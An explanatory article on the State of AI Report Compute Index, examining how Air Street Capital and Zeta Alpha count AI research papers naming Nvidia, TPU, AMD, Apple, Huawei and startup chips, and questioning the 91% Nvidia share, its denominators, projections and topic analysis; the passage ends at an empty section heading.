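# The State of AI Compute Index: which chips AI research papers name

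## What the index is and who publishes it

The State of AI Report Compute Index is a free set of online charts about the hardware used for artificial intelligence. One half of it shows how many openly available AI research papers name each listed chip in a given year. The venture capital firm Air Street Capital publishes the index, and the search company Zeta Alpha supplies the paper counts.

The index's main finding is that about 91% of these chip mentions are of Nvidia chips. Air Street gave that share for 2024 in Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024*, an article in the firm's newsletter, and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects the same share for 2026. The article's title is imprecise because the 91% is a share of chip mentions, so papers that name no chip aren't counted.

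### The publisher and its partner

Air Street Capital invests in AI companies in the United States and Europe. Nathan Benaich founded the firm, and Kahn (2024), the AI editor of *Fortune*, describes him as its solo general partner, meaning that he runs the funds without other partners. Benaich has a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research. He has invested in AI companies since 2013, according to *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The firm writes cheques of $500,000 to $10 million, and its fields include developer tools, infrastructure, biotechnology, security and defence (Benaich, *State of AI Report*). It has announced a third fund of $232 million.

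The index grew out of the *State of AI Report*, a long slide deck that Benaich has published every year since 2018, with Ian Hogarth as co-author until 2022. Each edition reviews a year of AI research, industry and politics, and since 2022 the report has also had a separate section on safety. It ends with predictions that the authors grade a year later. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026. The Compute Index has its own page on the report's website, so Air Street can update it between editions.

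Zeta Alpha, which runs a search platform for research papers, counts the papers. Its *State of AI Report*, a blog post on the second version of the index, directs readers to that platform to see the papers behind a count. Air Street publishes the charts and writes the commentary. This split affects how far to trust each part, because a search company produces the counts and an investor interprets them.

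Air Street emphasizes its independence. State of AI Report's *About The State of AI* distinguishes the report from "vendor-sponsored reports", and Benaich says that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. In *State of AI Report*, Benaich and Chalmers (2024) declare conflicts of interest as investors in, or advisers to, companies whose work the report cites, and refer readers to the firm's portfolio page for the names. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the following year's edition, describes the conflicts that Benaich acknowledges in that edition as "unspecified". In the launch essay for the latest edition, *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) names his investments as the robotics company Sereact, the self-driving company Wayve, Black Forest Labs (image generation), Odyssey (simulated worlds) and Profluent (protein design).

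Nobody pays for the report, but its publisher earns more if AI companies do well. This conflict of interest looks fairly mild for the paper counts, since none of those five companies makes a chip that the index tracks. But the 2024 declaration covers both public and private companies, so it does not by itself rule out a holding in Nvidia or one of its rivals.

Air Street also has views on the question that the index is meant to inform. Alongside the paper counts in its article on the 2024 figures, Air Street Press reported that the $6 billion investors had put into rival AI chip companies since 2016 was worth $31 billion in October 2024, and would have been worth $120 billion if invested in Nvidia shares. That month Benaich and Chalmers predicted that challengers would fail to make "any meaningful dent" in Nvidia's market position. These views don't make the counts wrong, but they are a reason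 to read the numbers separately from the prose around them.

### The chips in the charts

Most of the index's counts concern graphics processing units, or GPUs. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores that handle varied instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that do the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw computer graphics, but the chips also suit training neural networks, which is largely multiplying big grids of numbers. Most of those multiplications can be done at the same time, so GPUs have been the usual hardware for deep learning since about 2012.

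The charts include several kinds of Nvidia GPU. The data-centre cards sit in servers, have a lot of fast memory and link together so that many can train one model. They include the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020, the H100 and H200 (the "Hopper" generation) and the newer Blackwell chips. The RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 are consumer cards, which Nvidia sells mainly for gaming PCs and which a university group can afford to put under a desk. Jetson is a line of small, low-power GPU boards for use inside robots, drones and cameras. In Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025), Air Street and Zeta Alpha sorted papers from early 2025 by subject and found that robotics was almost 20 percentage points more common among papers naming a Jetson than in the whole sample. A high Nvidia share therefore includes gaming cards and robot boards as well as the expensive server chips that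 most people think of as AI hardware. AMD, the other large maker of GPUs, has a separate line in the charts for its MI250 and MI300 series.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one kind of job. It is less flexible than a general-purpose chip, but it can do that job faster or with less power. The best-known AI example is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which the company designed for neural networks and rents out through its cloud service. Most of the startup chips are ASICs too, but the index gives TPUs and startups their own lines. Its "ASIC" line cannot contain either group, because in the first edition it was smaller than either of those lines.

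The startup line now covers six companies. Cerebras builds processors the size of a silicon wafer, and Groq focuses on inference, which means running models after training. The others are Graphcore, SambaNova, China's Cambricon and Intel's Habana.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips that the buyer can configure as a custom circuit and later reconfigure. Researchers like them for testing a chip design before it is manufactured. Zeta Alpha included Huawei's Ascend 910, a Chinese data-centre accelerator, in the second version because US restrictions on Nvidia's best chips had made it more attractive to Chinese laboratories. Apple's M-series chips combine a Mac's main processor and a GPU on one piece of silicon, and they can run smaller models locally.

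### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

Both hardware and software keep researchers with Nvidia. CUDA, the company's platform for programming its GPUs, includes language extensions, compilers and libraries. It runs on both the gaming card and the A100, so a student can write code on a desktop and later move it to a large cluster with few changes. Nvidia had more than 3 million developers on its platform by 2022, according to State of AI (2022).

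Many AI researchers never write CUDA code. They write Python in a framework such as PyTorch, which runs each operation using a small GPU program called a kernel. On Nvidia cards, many of these kernels come from libraries that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years. If a project uses only common operations, moving it to an AMD card or a TPU may take little work, since AMD and Google also provide kernels for those operations.

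Moving unusual code to another vendor's chips takes a lot of work, and much research code is unusual. If a paper depends on a hand-written CUDA kernel, somebody has to rewrite it for the other vendor's tools, work out why it now runs slowly, and check that the results still match. Until then, the new results are hard to compare with earlier ones. A doctoral student with a deadline gains little from this work. Researchers also tend to build on code that others have released, so one group's choice of CUDA gives the next group a reason to choose it. This probably keeps Nvidia's share of mentions high even in years when a rival chip is competitive on price or speed.

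Air Street interprets its own figures in much the same way. In the 2025 edition, Air Street Press listed easier porting to Groq's chips among the factors that could change later counts. A year later, it wrote that startup chips were settling into niches rather than "breaking CUDA".

### Editions since 2022

Air Street has updated the index at irregular intervals and has not always given an update a version number:

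- October 2022: launch, in the *State of AI Report* of 11 October.
- December 2022: V2, with counts that Zeta Alpha took on 4 December.
- Early 2024: V3, in which Air Street Press (2024) gave final counts for 2023.
- Final figures for 2024: an unnumbered update, by which time Apple, AMD and Groq had joined the charts.
- June 2025: v4, with counts to 1 June and the analysis of research subjects.
- June 2026: v6, with counts to 1 June.
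- July 2026: v7, with v6's paper counts unchanged and newer data on GPU clusters.
- September 2026: a refresh of the live charts, with counts to 1 September.

The numbering implies that a v5 appeared between June 2025 and June 2026, plausibly in the *State of AI Report* of October 2025. In its launch essay for that report, Air Street Press (2025) summarised new findings on Nvidia chips in research (Hopper and Jetson rising, older GPUs declining) but gave them no version number.

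The 2022 launch edition gave ratios, while later editions give counts and percentages. State of AI found that AI papers used GPUs 131 times more often than ASICs, 90 times more often than the chips of five startups combined (Groq was not yet among them), 78 times more often than Google's TPU and 23 times more often than FPGAs. If GPUs count as 1, the other four groups add up to 1/131 + 1/90 + 1/78 + 1/23, or about 0.075, which gives GPUs a share of 1/1.075, or 93%. That is close to today's 91%, but the two figures are not fully comparable because the slide uses "GPUs" and "NVIDIA's chips" interchangeably and the list of rivals has grown since.

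### Paper counts and cluster charts

The name "Compute Index" covers two collections of data that have little in common beyond their subject. Benaich, in the reference page for the whole *State of AI* site, defines the index as a tracker of computing clusters and omits the paper counts. The 91% comes entirely from the paper counts, which are the subject here and are evidence of what researchers report using. In a later page on the launch edition, *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) warn that the paper analysis did not directly measure chips shipped, installed capacity, revenue or how heavily private data centres use their machines.

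The cluster half of the index covers installed and promised hardware. Four charts in State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) count Nvidia data-centre GPUs by owner or operator, with one chart each for the A100, Hopper, Blackwell and Grace-Blackwell (Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia packages with its own Grace processor). The two Blackwell charts separate deployed GPUs from those that operators are still installing or have only announced. A fifth chart shows the total computing capacity, in gigawatts of power, that OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted from each group of chip suppliers. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) lists the evidence for each entry, which comes from company announcements, securities filings, the Top500 list of supercomputers and trade reporting. The quality of this evidence varies a lot. National computing centres publish exact numbers, such as the 23,536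 GPUs in Germany's JUPITER machine, but the figure of 550,000 deployed GPUs for Colossus 2, the largest private site on the list, is based on a post by Elon Musk.

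## How a chip mention is counted and what the 91% is a share of

The paper counts are documented far less thoroughly than the cluster charts. The State of AI Report's sources page only credits them to Zeta Alpha and gives the date of the last refresh. But a reader can piece together most of the procedure from short notes in the various editions.

### From a search to a yearly total

Zeta Alpha starts from the collection of papers behind its own search platform. In the notes to the live charts, State of AI Report calls these "open source AI papers", presumably meaning papers that anyone can read for free, such as preprints. Neither company gives the collection's sources or size. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* puts the number of AI publications in 2022 above 240,000. Zeta Alpha found about 21,000 papers from that year that name Nvidia chips, or about 9% of that number,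 though the comparison is rough because the two collections differ. The index's totals evidently leave out most AI papers from 2022, either because Zeta Alpha doesn't hold them or because they name no listed chip.

Zeta Alpha then searches the collection for chip names and counts the results. In its post on V2, Zeta Alpha said it had extrapolated the 2022 figures from "a result count" and filtered out GitHub documentation and Hugging Face resources. People who share code on GitHub or models on Hugging Face often note which GPU they tested on, so without the filter the count would have included many pages that aren't papers. Later editions don't mention the filter, though Zeta Alpha has probably kept it.

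The next step is to group the chip models by vendor. For the 2024 figures, Air Street Press listed these models:

- Nvidia: 2080, RTX 3090, 4090, K80, P100, V100, A100, H100, Titan and Jetson.
- AMD: MI250, MI300 and MI300X.

The list leaves out some chips that AI researchers use, such as Nvidia's RTX A6000 workstation card and AMD's MI210. If Zeta Alpha searches only for the listed names, it also misses papers that give no model name, only a phrase like "four Nvidia GPUs". Air Street has since extended the list. The June 2025 edition paired the H200 with the H100, and a year later the list also included the Blackwell chips and the RTX 50-series gaming cards. Adding names keeps the index current with new products, but each new name can also raise a vendor's total slightly.

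Finally, Air Street adds up the papers for each vendor and year. Its description leaves it unclear whether a paper that names both an A100 and a V100 counts once for Nvidia or once for each chip. Air Street Press's 2026 counts are consistent with either method. Those for the A100, the H100/H200, the RTX 4090 and the Blackwell chips add up to 32,609, well below Nvidia's total of 44,715, and the older and smaller cards could account for the difference under either method. Anyone with the full Nvidia chart could check by adding up its bars. A sum above Nvidia's total would mean that Air Street counts each paper only once per vendor.

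### Using a chip and naming it

The release articles, the chart notes and the sources page do not include the search queries, so readers can't check how Zeta Alpha handles chip names that have other meanings. TPU also stands for thermoplastic polyurethane, a flexible plastic that appears in papers on soft robots. Titan was a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as well as a series of Nvidia cards. A careful query would require "Google" or "Nvidia" nearby, and Zeta Alpha may well do this. TPU mentions rose from 167 in the final count for 2023 to 1,702 a year later, and without the queries, outsiders can't tell how much of that increase came from a change in the search.

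The startup line may include papers that used no startup chips. Air Street identifies this group by company, not chip model, so the search term may be just the company's name. In V3, Air Street Press (2024) noted that almost all papers using startup chips have authors from the startup. If the search covers author affiliations, a paper by a Cerebras employee would match even if all its experiments ran on A100s.

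A larger uncertainty is whether a paper that only compares or discusses a chip counts as using it. Engineers who design an FPGA accelerator usually measure it against an Nvidia GPU, so their paper would probably add one mention to the FPGA count and one to the Nvidia count. A survey of AI hardware can name a dozen chips without reporting any experiments on them. Benaich and Hogarth describe the 2022 analysis as covering "mentions or use", and Benaich (2023), in *State of AI Report 2023*, refers to "hardware reported in papers". Both descriptions suggest that the index counts use and mention together. This probably raises Nvidia's share somewhat, since its GPUs are the standard baseline for comparisons, but the size of the effect is unknown.

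Air Street and Zeta Alpha give no error rate. Someone could easily estimate one by reading 200 randomly chosen matched papers and counting how many of the teams ran their experiments on the matched chip. The error rate matters most for the small vendors. Fifty false matches would make up 0.1% of Nvidia's 2024 count and 19% of AMD's.

Other researchers have documented similar work more fully. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), Hugging Face's audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform, names the documents searched, gives examples of the signals used (such as "CUDA" for Nvidia) and describes the method in an appendix. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which covers 34,828 conference papers, includes a survey of 229 authors that compares the hardware use they had reported with their true use. A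 survey like this would improve the Compute Index the most. Benaich does list a companion page with 24 answers about the compute data, some on how to interpret the counts.

### Share of mentions and share of papers

One chip mention is one paper that Zeta Alpha has matched to a listed chip. The 2024 headline used the term "AI papers", and the 2026 edition uses the more accurate "chip-citation counts".

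Air Street has described other denominators inaccurately too. In V3 it reported that 160 papers used the H100, or 0.55% of "all AI research papers", but 160 is 0.55% of about 29,000, the number of papers naming Nvidia chips. In June 2025 it put the startups at 1.6% of papers mentioning "any startup challenger AI accelerator", but their share of that group would have to be 100%. The 1.6% is their share of the tracked total (695 of 43,300).

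An invented set of ten papers shows why the denominator matters:

| Papers | Chips named |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A100 |
| 4 | A100 and RTX 4090 |
| 5 | A100 and Google TPU |
| 6 | V100 and AMD MI300 |
| 7 | Google TPU |
| 8, 9 and 10 | none |

Six of the ten papers name an Nvidia chip, so Nvidia's share of all papers is 60%. Its share of the seven papers that name any chip is 86%. For the share of mentions, each paper counts once for every vendor it names. That gives Nvidia six mentions, Google two and AMD one, so Nvidia's share is 67%. If paper 4 counted twice because it names two Nvidia models, Nvidia's share would be seven of ten, or 70%.

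The index's 91% is a share of mentions, like the 67% or the 70%. Papers 8, 9 and 10 don't affect a share of mentions. With thirty such papers instead of three, Nvidia's share of mentions would stay the same, but its share of all papers would fall to 16%.

The counting rule makes little difference to the finding that Nvidia dominates among papers that name a chip. In 2024, all other vendors and chip types together had about 4,600 mentions. If Air Street counts each paper once per vendor, and no paper names both an Nvidia chip and a rival, Nvidia appears in 91% of the papers that name a chip. Any overlap would raise that share. If Air Street instead counts each chip model separately, and a tenth of Nvidia's mentions are repeats within the same paper, Nvidia's share of those papers could be as low as 90%.

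The papers that name no chip are a bigger unknown. There could be many of them, since Hugging Face found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of the top open models.

### Reworking the 2024 figure

Air Street didn't show how it calculated the 91%, but the figure is consistent with its published counts. Zeta Alpha counted 44,389 Nvidia mentions for 2024. The article reporting that count gives no overall total, but in June 2025 Air Street Press put the 2024 total at nearly 49,000. Dividing the Nvidia count by that total gives about 91%.

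The counts in the original article give Nvidia a share of 93% rather than 91%. The article lists 1,702 mentions for TPUs, 586 for the startups, and 955 for Huawei, AMD and Apple together, which brings the total including Nvidia to 47,632. The missing mentions, somewhat more than 1,000, are presumably of FPGAs and other ASICs, which the index tracks but the article left out.

Either percentage is defensible. Someone asking which companies compete with Nvidia to train and run models might prefer 93%, because many researchers use FPGAs to prototype circuits, not as a substitute for a GPU. But comparisons between years need the same denominator, because switching would look like a two-point change in Nvidia's share.

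### Projected and final counts

The latest year in each edition is partly an estimate. For V2, Zeta Alpha extrapolated only the last four weeks of 2022. For V3, Air Street extrapolated 2024 from January alone. For 2025 and 2026, it combined actual counts up to 1 June with a "volume-adjusted" forecast for the remaining months.

Air Street gives no formula for the adjustment. The simplest version would divide the count so far by the share of a year's papers that normally appear by that date. If 40% of papers usually appear by 1 June, and 200 papers have named a chip by then, the projection is 200 / 0.4 = 500. This assumes that papers naming the chip are spread over the year in the same way as papers in general. The projection will be too low if the share of papers naming the chip rises during the year, and too high if it falls.

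The June 2025 projection can now be tested. Air Street's 2026 edition gives AMD's final 2025 figure directly, but the overall and Nvidia totals have to be estimated from its growth rates. It projects 49,339 mentions overall for 2026, up 10.7%, which implies about 44,600 for 2025. It projects 44,715 for Nvidia, up 10.9%, which implies about 40,300.

| 2025 | Projected in June 2025 | Final count | Error of the projection |
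|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked total | 43,300 | about 44,600 | 3% too low |
| Nvidia | 38,735 | about 40,300 | 4% too low |
| All others together | 4,565 | about 4,250 | 7% too high |
| AMD | about 520 | 251 | about twice too high |

The projection was close for the total and for Nvidia. Air Street had expected AMD mentions to nearly double from 264 in 2024, which would have been roughly 520, but they fell slightly to 251.

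Noise is unlikely to explain an error this large, even in a small count. If about 40% of the year's papers had appeared by 1 June, a projection of 520 implies that Zeta Alpha had already found about 210 papers naming AMD chips. Only about 40 more would then have appeared in the remaining seven months. It's hard to believe that researchers nearly stopped naming AMD chips in June. More likely, Zeta Alpha changed its search, or a later correction removed papers from the earlier months.

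Air Street may have made such a correction in the 2026 edition, where it calls the 2025 figures "final normalized" counts without explaining what it normalized. It could have removed duplicates, such as a preprint and the conference version of the same paper, or adjusted for growth in Zeta Alpha's collection or in the number of AI papers overall. These changes would affect what the 10.7% growth rate means. If Air Street adjusted for the number of papers, for example, the rate would mean that researchers name chips more often per paper, not just that they write more papers.

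Air Street now expects AMD mentions to rise from 251 to 472 in 2026, and writes that they "nearly doubled", although the year isn't over. It made almost the same forecast a year earlier, also from five months of data, and AMD mentions fell. The new forecast may still turn out right, especially if Zeta Alpha has fixed whatever went wrong. Air Street sensibly compares 2026 with the final 2025 count, but 472 mentions would be about 9% below the June 2025 projection. The projected increases for Huawei and Apple also start from small counts and deserve similar caution. The September 2026 refresh should be more reliable because it uses eight months of counts instead of five.

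The June 2025 edition also analyses the research subjects of 6,356 papers from 1 January to 1 June 2025. The papers came from Zeta Alpha's data, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, sorted them by topic. They are probably only a subset of the chip-naming papers found by June. If they were all of them, and each counted as one mention, reaching the projected 43,300 mentions by December would have required more than four times as many papers per month for the rest of the year. A paper that names several chips adds several mentions, but the 6,356 papers would have had to average nearly three each for the projection to hold at an even monthly pace. Air Street doesn't explain how it chose the papers, so their mix of subjects may not match that of the full count.

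## Which chips the papers name, 2022 to 2026

Mentions of Nvidia chips more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, fell in 2025, and are projected to recover in 2026. No rival has had nearly as many mentions in any of those years. The 2026 row below uses the June projection, not the September refresh of the live charts.

| Year | Nvidia | TPU | AMD | Huawei | Apple | Startups | Nvidia share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
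| 2022 (projected) | over 21,000 | 257 | | | | 172 | |
| 2023 (final) | over 29,000 | 167 | | | | 243 | 94% |
| 2024 (final) | 44,389 | 1,702 | 264 | 87 | 604 | 586 | 91% |
| 2025 (final) | about 40,300 | | 251 | 137 | 741 | | about 90% |
| 2026 (projected) | 44,715 | | 472 | 213 | 998 | 655 | 91% |

Cells are blank where the written editions don't give a figure. Nvidia's 2025 count and share are calculated from published growth rates. Huawei's 2024 count is the 955 papers that Air Street reported for Huawei, AMD and Apple together, minus the AMD and Apple counts. The startups' 2026 count is the sum of six company figures. The startups column includes Groq only from 2024.

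The table leaves out FPGAs, which appeared in far more papers than TPUs did in the early years. Zeta Alpha counted 740 papers naming FPGAs in 2022, and Air Street Press reported 823 for 2023, about five times the TPU count.

### The dip in 2025

Nvidia mentions grew by nearly 40% in 2023 and by about half in 2024, then fell by about 9%. Air Street called the accompanying drop in the tracked total the first in six years. Mentions of all the other chips together fell by about 8%, so Nvidia's share hardly changed, and the cause of the drop is probably not specific to Nvidia.

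In the June 2025 edition, Air Street Press offered several explanations:

- Research begun on new H100 and H200 clusters in late 2024 would not reach publication until late 2025.
- Large industrial labs were publishing less of their work.
- More authors were using shared clouds and managed APIs (services that run a model for the user), and so were less likely to name the chip underneath.
- Rising GPU costs and good open models were pushing academics away from full training runs and towards inference and light fine-tuning.

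Air Street didn't test any of these explanations directly, but the first implied that Hopper mentions would climb once the delayed papers came out. The later figures fit that prediction fairly well. Mentions of the H100 and H200 should rise by about 5,200 in 2026, while Nvidia's total rises by only about 4,400. Without Hopper, Nvidia's count would be falling for a second year. The evidence for a rebound within 2025 is weaker, since Nvidia's final count was only about 4% above the June projection.

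Secrecy at the big labs looks like a poor explanation for the dip. The tracked total fell by more than 4,000 mentions, which is a lot of papers for a handful of companies to withhold in one year. Air Street Press also says that frontier labs have not become more open since, yet the count is recovering. The use of APIs doesn't explain the recovery either, unless researchers have gone back to running their own hardware. Secrecy and API use could both still be lowering the count. Cost also seems a weak explanation, because a team that switches from training to fine-tuning still needs a GPU and can still name it in the paper.

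The number of papers in Zeta Alpha's collection may also have changed, or the unexplained normalization of the 2025 figures may have lowered them. Publishing the collection's size for each year would show whether it changed. The rebound is still a projection, although a 9% miss on the total would be much larger than last year's 3% miss.

### The TPU jump

Nvidia's share fell from its peak of 94% in 2023 to 91% in 2024, almost entirely because of TPUs. The number of papers naming TPUs fell from 257 to 167 in 2023, then rose to 1,702 in 2024. If it had stayed at 167, Nvidia's share in 2024 would have been between 93% and 94%. The only visible drop in Nvidia's share in the index therefore depends on whether this increase was real, and Air Street Press reported it without giving a cause.

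A change in the search may explain the increase. The count rose sharply once and then stopped rising. Air Street expected a slight decline in 2025 and projects a further 7% decline in 2026. A broader search term would produce a single rise like that, whereas a new community of TPU users would probably have kept growing for more than a year.

The earlier TPU counts also look low. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a dataset of notable AI models, lists 44 trained on one generation of TPU, the v3, compared with 85 trained on the A100. Google developed many notable models, so TPUs are bound to have a larger share in that dataset than in ordinary papers. Even so, the 2023 ratio of about one TPU paper for every 170 Nvidia papers is far lower, and it's odd that TPU mentions fell by a third in a year when Nvidia's rose so much.

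The best evidence that the rise in papers naming TPUs was real comes from V3. In early 2024, Air Street published the final 2023 count alongside an extrapolation from January that already implied a high TPU count for 2024. If both figures came from the same search, at least part of the rise was real, though a change to the search later in the year could have added the rest.

A change in Zeta Alpha's search or in the papers it holds seems slightly more likely than a tenfold rise in use. Zeta Alpha could settle this by running today's search on papers from 2023. Air Street's article on the 2024 figures reports growth of almost 1,000%, which matches the old count of 167, so nobody appears to have revised the baseline by then.

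Air Street hasn't given a figure for TPU mentions in 2026, but its other figures limit the range. Subtracting Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, Apple and the startups from the tracked total leaves about 2,290 mentions for TPUs, FPGAs and other ASICs combined. Air Street also ranks Apple first among chips from companies other than Nvidia and Google, which suggests that TPUs have more mentions than Apple's 998.

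### AMD, Huawei and Apple

Apple was already far ahead of AMD in 2024, by 604 mentions to 264, and led by about three to one in 2025, although the 2026 edition presents it as having overtaken AMD. The 2026 projection narrows the ratio to about two to one, so AMD is catching up if the projection holds. AMD's count had been flat until then, and Air Street's forecast of a similar surge in 2025 was wrong.

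Air Street attributes Apple's growth to researchers running models locally and to developers' everyday work, which seems right. Many researchers own a Mac, and a paper may name its chip only because the authors timed a small model on a laptop. AMD's listed chips are all data-centre accelerators, which aren't used in laptops, so Apple's 998 mentions and AMD's 472 probably reflect rather different activities.

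Mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 have grown the most steadily. Zeta Alpha described the chip's count in 2022 as very low. It had 87 mentions in 2024 and 137 in 2025, and the projection for 2026 is 213, a rise of more than 50% each year. The 2026 figure would still be only 0.4% of the tracked total. Hugging Face's audit of popular open models likewise found only one notable lab, China's Zhipu AI, whose documents recorded training on Ascend chips. Chinese labs may well use more Huawei hardware than they disclose.

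The three companies' combined mentions rise from 1,129 in 2025 to a projected 1,683, an increase of almost half. Their combined share rises only from 2.5% to 3.4%.

### The startups and the Groq deal

Three companies have led the startup group since 2022. Graphcore, a British chip designer, was first that year, followed by Habana, Cambricon, Cerebras and SambaNova. Cerebras moved into first place in 2023, which Air Street linked to the company's work with open-source developers, and kept the lead in 2024. Groq entered the charts that year in second place. For 2026, Air Street projects these counts:

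| Company | Projected mentions, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Groq | 264 |
| Cerebras | 242 |
| SambaNova | 52 |
| Graphcore | 40 |
| Cambricon | 33 |
| Habana | 24 |

Groq leads by only 22 papers, and that lead is based on a projection. Cerebras was still ahead in 2025, with about 224 mentions to Groq's 177, as calculated from the growth rates. The two companies now account for more than three quarters of the group's mentions. Mentions of Graphcore, which SoftBank bought in 2024, have been declining, and Habana has dropped from second place to last.

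Mentions of the group rose from 243 in 2023 to 586 in 2024, partly because Groq was added to it. Groq ranked below Cerebras, so it had at most half of the 586 mentions, and the other five companies had at least 293. Their mentions grew by at least a fifth, but perhaps not by much more.

Most papers using startup chips have had authors from the chip company, so the counts have partly measured how much each startup's own researchers publish. That may be changing, since Air Street wrote in 2024 and 2025 that almost all such papers had company authors, but in 2026 only that they "often" do. One plausible reason is that Groq and Cerebras now sell inference as an online service, so a student can send prompts to an open model running on Groq's chips, and name Groq in the paper, without programming the hardware. Air Street credits Groq's growth to academic inference work, encouraged by popular demonstrations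 of how fast the chips respond.

Groq's relationship with Nvidia also complicates the startup count. Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia on a non-exclusive basis. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff moved to Nvidia, but Groq said it would continue as an independent company. The 2026 edition is therefore inaccurate in saying that Nvidia acquired Groq in December 2025. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, calls the deal a "$20B acquihire", meaning an acquisition made largely to hire the company's staff.

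Nvidia now has its own Groq chip, which Wheatley (2026) reported on in August in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*. "Groq" in a paper may soon refer to an Nvidia chip, and Air Street will have to decide where to count it. Moving all 264 of Groq's projected mentions to Nvidia would raise Nvidia's share by only about half a percentage point, but it would cut the startup total by 40%.

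Cerebras and Nvidia also announced a multiyear collaboration on 1 December 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 systems will handle prefill, when a model processes the user's prompt, and Cerebras's CS-3 machines will handle decode, when it generates the answer. Papers on such a system would presumably name both vendors, so naming a startup's chip would no longer suggest that the researchers had chosen an alternative to Nvidia.

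### How long Nvidia's chips take to reach the papers

Nvidia's total combines chips of very different ages. The Nvidia chip that papers name most often in 2026 is the A100. Nvidia announced it in May 2020 and said it was already shipping to customers.

| Chip | First available | Projected mentions, 2026 | Change from 2025 | Peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | December 2017 | | −34% | 2023 |
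| A100 | May 2020 | 15,327 | +0.4% | levelling off |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | | −23% | 2024 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 6,557 | +9% | still rising |
| H100/H200 | October 2022 (H100) | 9,823 | +111% | still rising |
| Blackwell | around the end of 2024 | 902 | 4.5 times as many | still rising |

Mentions of the V100 peaked between five and six years after its release, and those of the RTX 3090 peaked after about four. The A100 has levelled off after six years at about a third of all Nvidia mentions. Chips therefore seem to peak typically four to six years after launch, but only two of these chips have clearly passed their peak.

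Writing and publishing take only part of that time. Air Street expected research begun on Hopper clusters in late 2024 to appear roughly a year later. The rest comes mostly from universities and public computing centres keeping their machines for years. In 2022, five years after its release, the V100 still had about twice as many mentions as either the A100 or the RTX 3090.

Growth in the number of papers also makes chips' mention counts peak later. Nvidia mentions rose by nearly 40% in 2023, so the V100 could have lost a quarter of its share that year and still reached a record count. Its share almost certainly peaked earlier. Delays measured by share would be a better guide to when a new chip will matter, but Air Street's written editions rarely give shares for single chips.

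The H100, an expensive chip, spread slowly at first. Only 160 papers named it in 2023, its first full year on the market, despite heavy press coverage. Air Street's growth rates imply roughly 2,200 mentions of the H100 and H200 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2025, with 9,823 projected for 2026. Part of this rise comes from the H200, a later version with more memory.

The RTX 4090 went on sale in the same month that the first H100s shipped. It had about 6,000 mentions in 2025, still well ahead of the H100 and H200 combined, which pass it only in the 2026 projection. Price is the most likely reason, since using an H100 usually meant renting one in the cloud or waiting for time on a shared cluster.

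Blackwell's 902 mentions are harder to interpret. The chips had about 200 mentions in 2025, slightly more than the H100 in its first full year, but their second year looks weaker than Hopper's. The search terms may partly explain this. Air Street says Zeta Alpha tracks Blackwell as B100, B200 and B300, but State of AI Report notes that the B100 never shipped at scale and that most Blackwell chips ship inside GB200 and GB300 systems. If the search looks for "B200" as a separate word, it misses every paper that uses only the name "GB200".

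### What researchers use each chip for

The June 2025 study of research subjects used GPT-4o-mini's topic labels for 6,356 papers. For each chip, Air Street compared a topic's share of the papers naming that chip with its share of the whole sample. For example, if language models were the topic of 25% of all the papers and 40% of the papers naming a chip, that chip would score +15 percentage points on that topic.

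Air Street reported only pairs of chip and topic with at least three papers, and dropped differences of less than one point in either direction. These are some of the larger differences:

| Topic | Chip | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | AMD MI300 | +42.53 |
| Robotics | Nvidia Jetson | +19.59 |
| Edge computing | Nvidia Jetson | +8.94 |
| Quantization | AMD MI300 | +8.38 |
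| Multimodal models | Apple M4 | +8.32 |
| Reinforcement learning | Huawei Ascend | +7.78 |
| Language models | ASICs | −9.77 |

The Jetson results are easy to believe, since the boards are made for robotics and edge computing (running models on the device itself). The MI300 result also makes sense, because the chip's unusually large memory suits large language models and few people would buy one for anything else.

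The samples for the rarer chips are tiny. Air Street doesn't give the number of papers per chip, but AMD had about 0.6% of all mentions in 2025. That share of this sample would be about 36 papers, divided between the MI250 and the MI300. The number could have been twice that, since AMD's count in June was much higher than the final figure suggests. With 30 MI300 papers, the margin of error on the language-model result would be about 17 points either way, which is too wide to justify two decimal places, although the direction of the result would hold.

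The smaller differences are much less reliable. If 1% of the sample were about quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory), three quantization papers out of 32 MI300 papers would be enough to give the MI300 its +8.38 points. By a similar estimate, the sample had about 20 Huawei papers, so Huawei's +7.78 points on reinforcement learning amounts to fewer than two papers more than expected.

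The three-paper minimum was presumably meant to remove flukes, but for rare chips it also selects for large positive scores. Suppose 20 papers name a chip and a topic makes up 3% of the sample. Normally, one or none of those 20 papers would be on that topic, too few for the pair to appear in the results. If the pair does appear, the topic accounts for at least 15% of the chip's papers, which gives a score of at least +12. Any rare chip listed with a small topic will therefore seem strongly associated with it. With dozens of chips and topics to pair, some of these associations will be due to chance.

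Air Street also gives no error rate for the labels. GPT-4o-mini can probably tell a robotics paper from one on speech, but many papers fit several of these topics. A paper on quantizing a language model could reasonably go under either heading, and the MI300's two largest scores depend on where GPT-4o-mini put such papers.

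## Whether paper counts measure or predict hardware concentration

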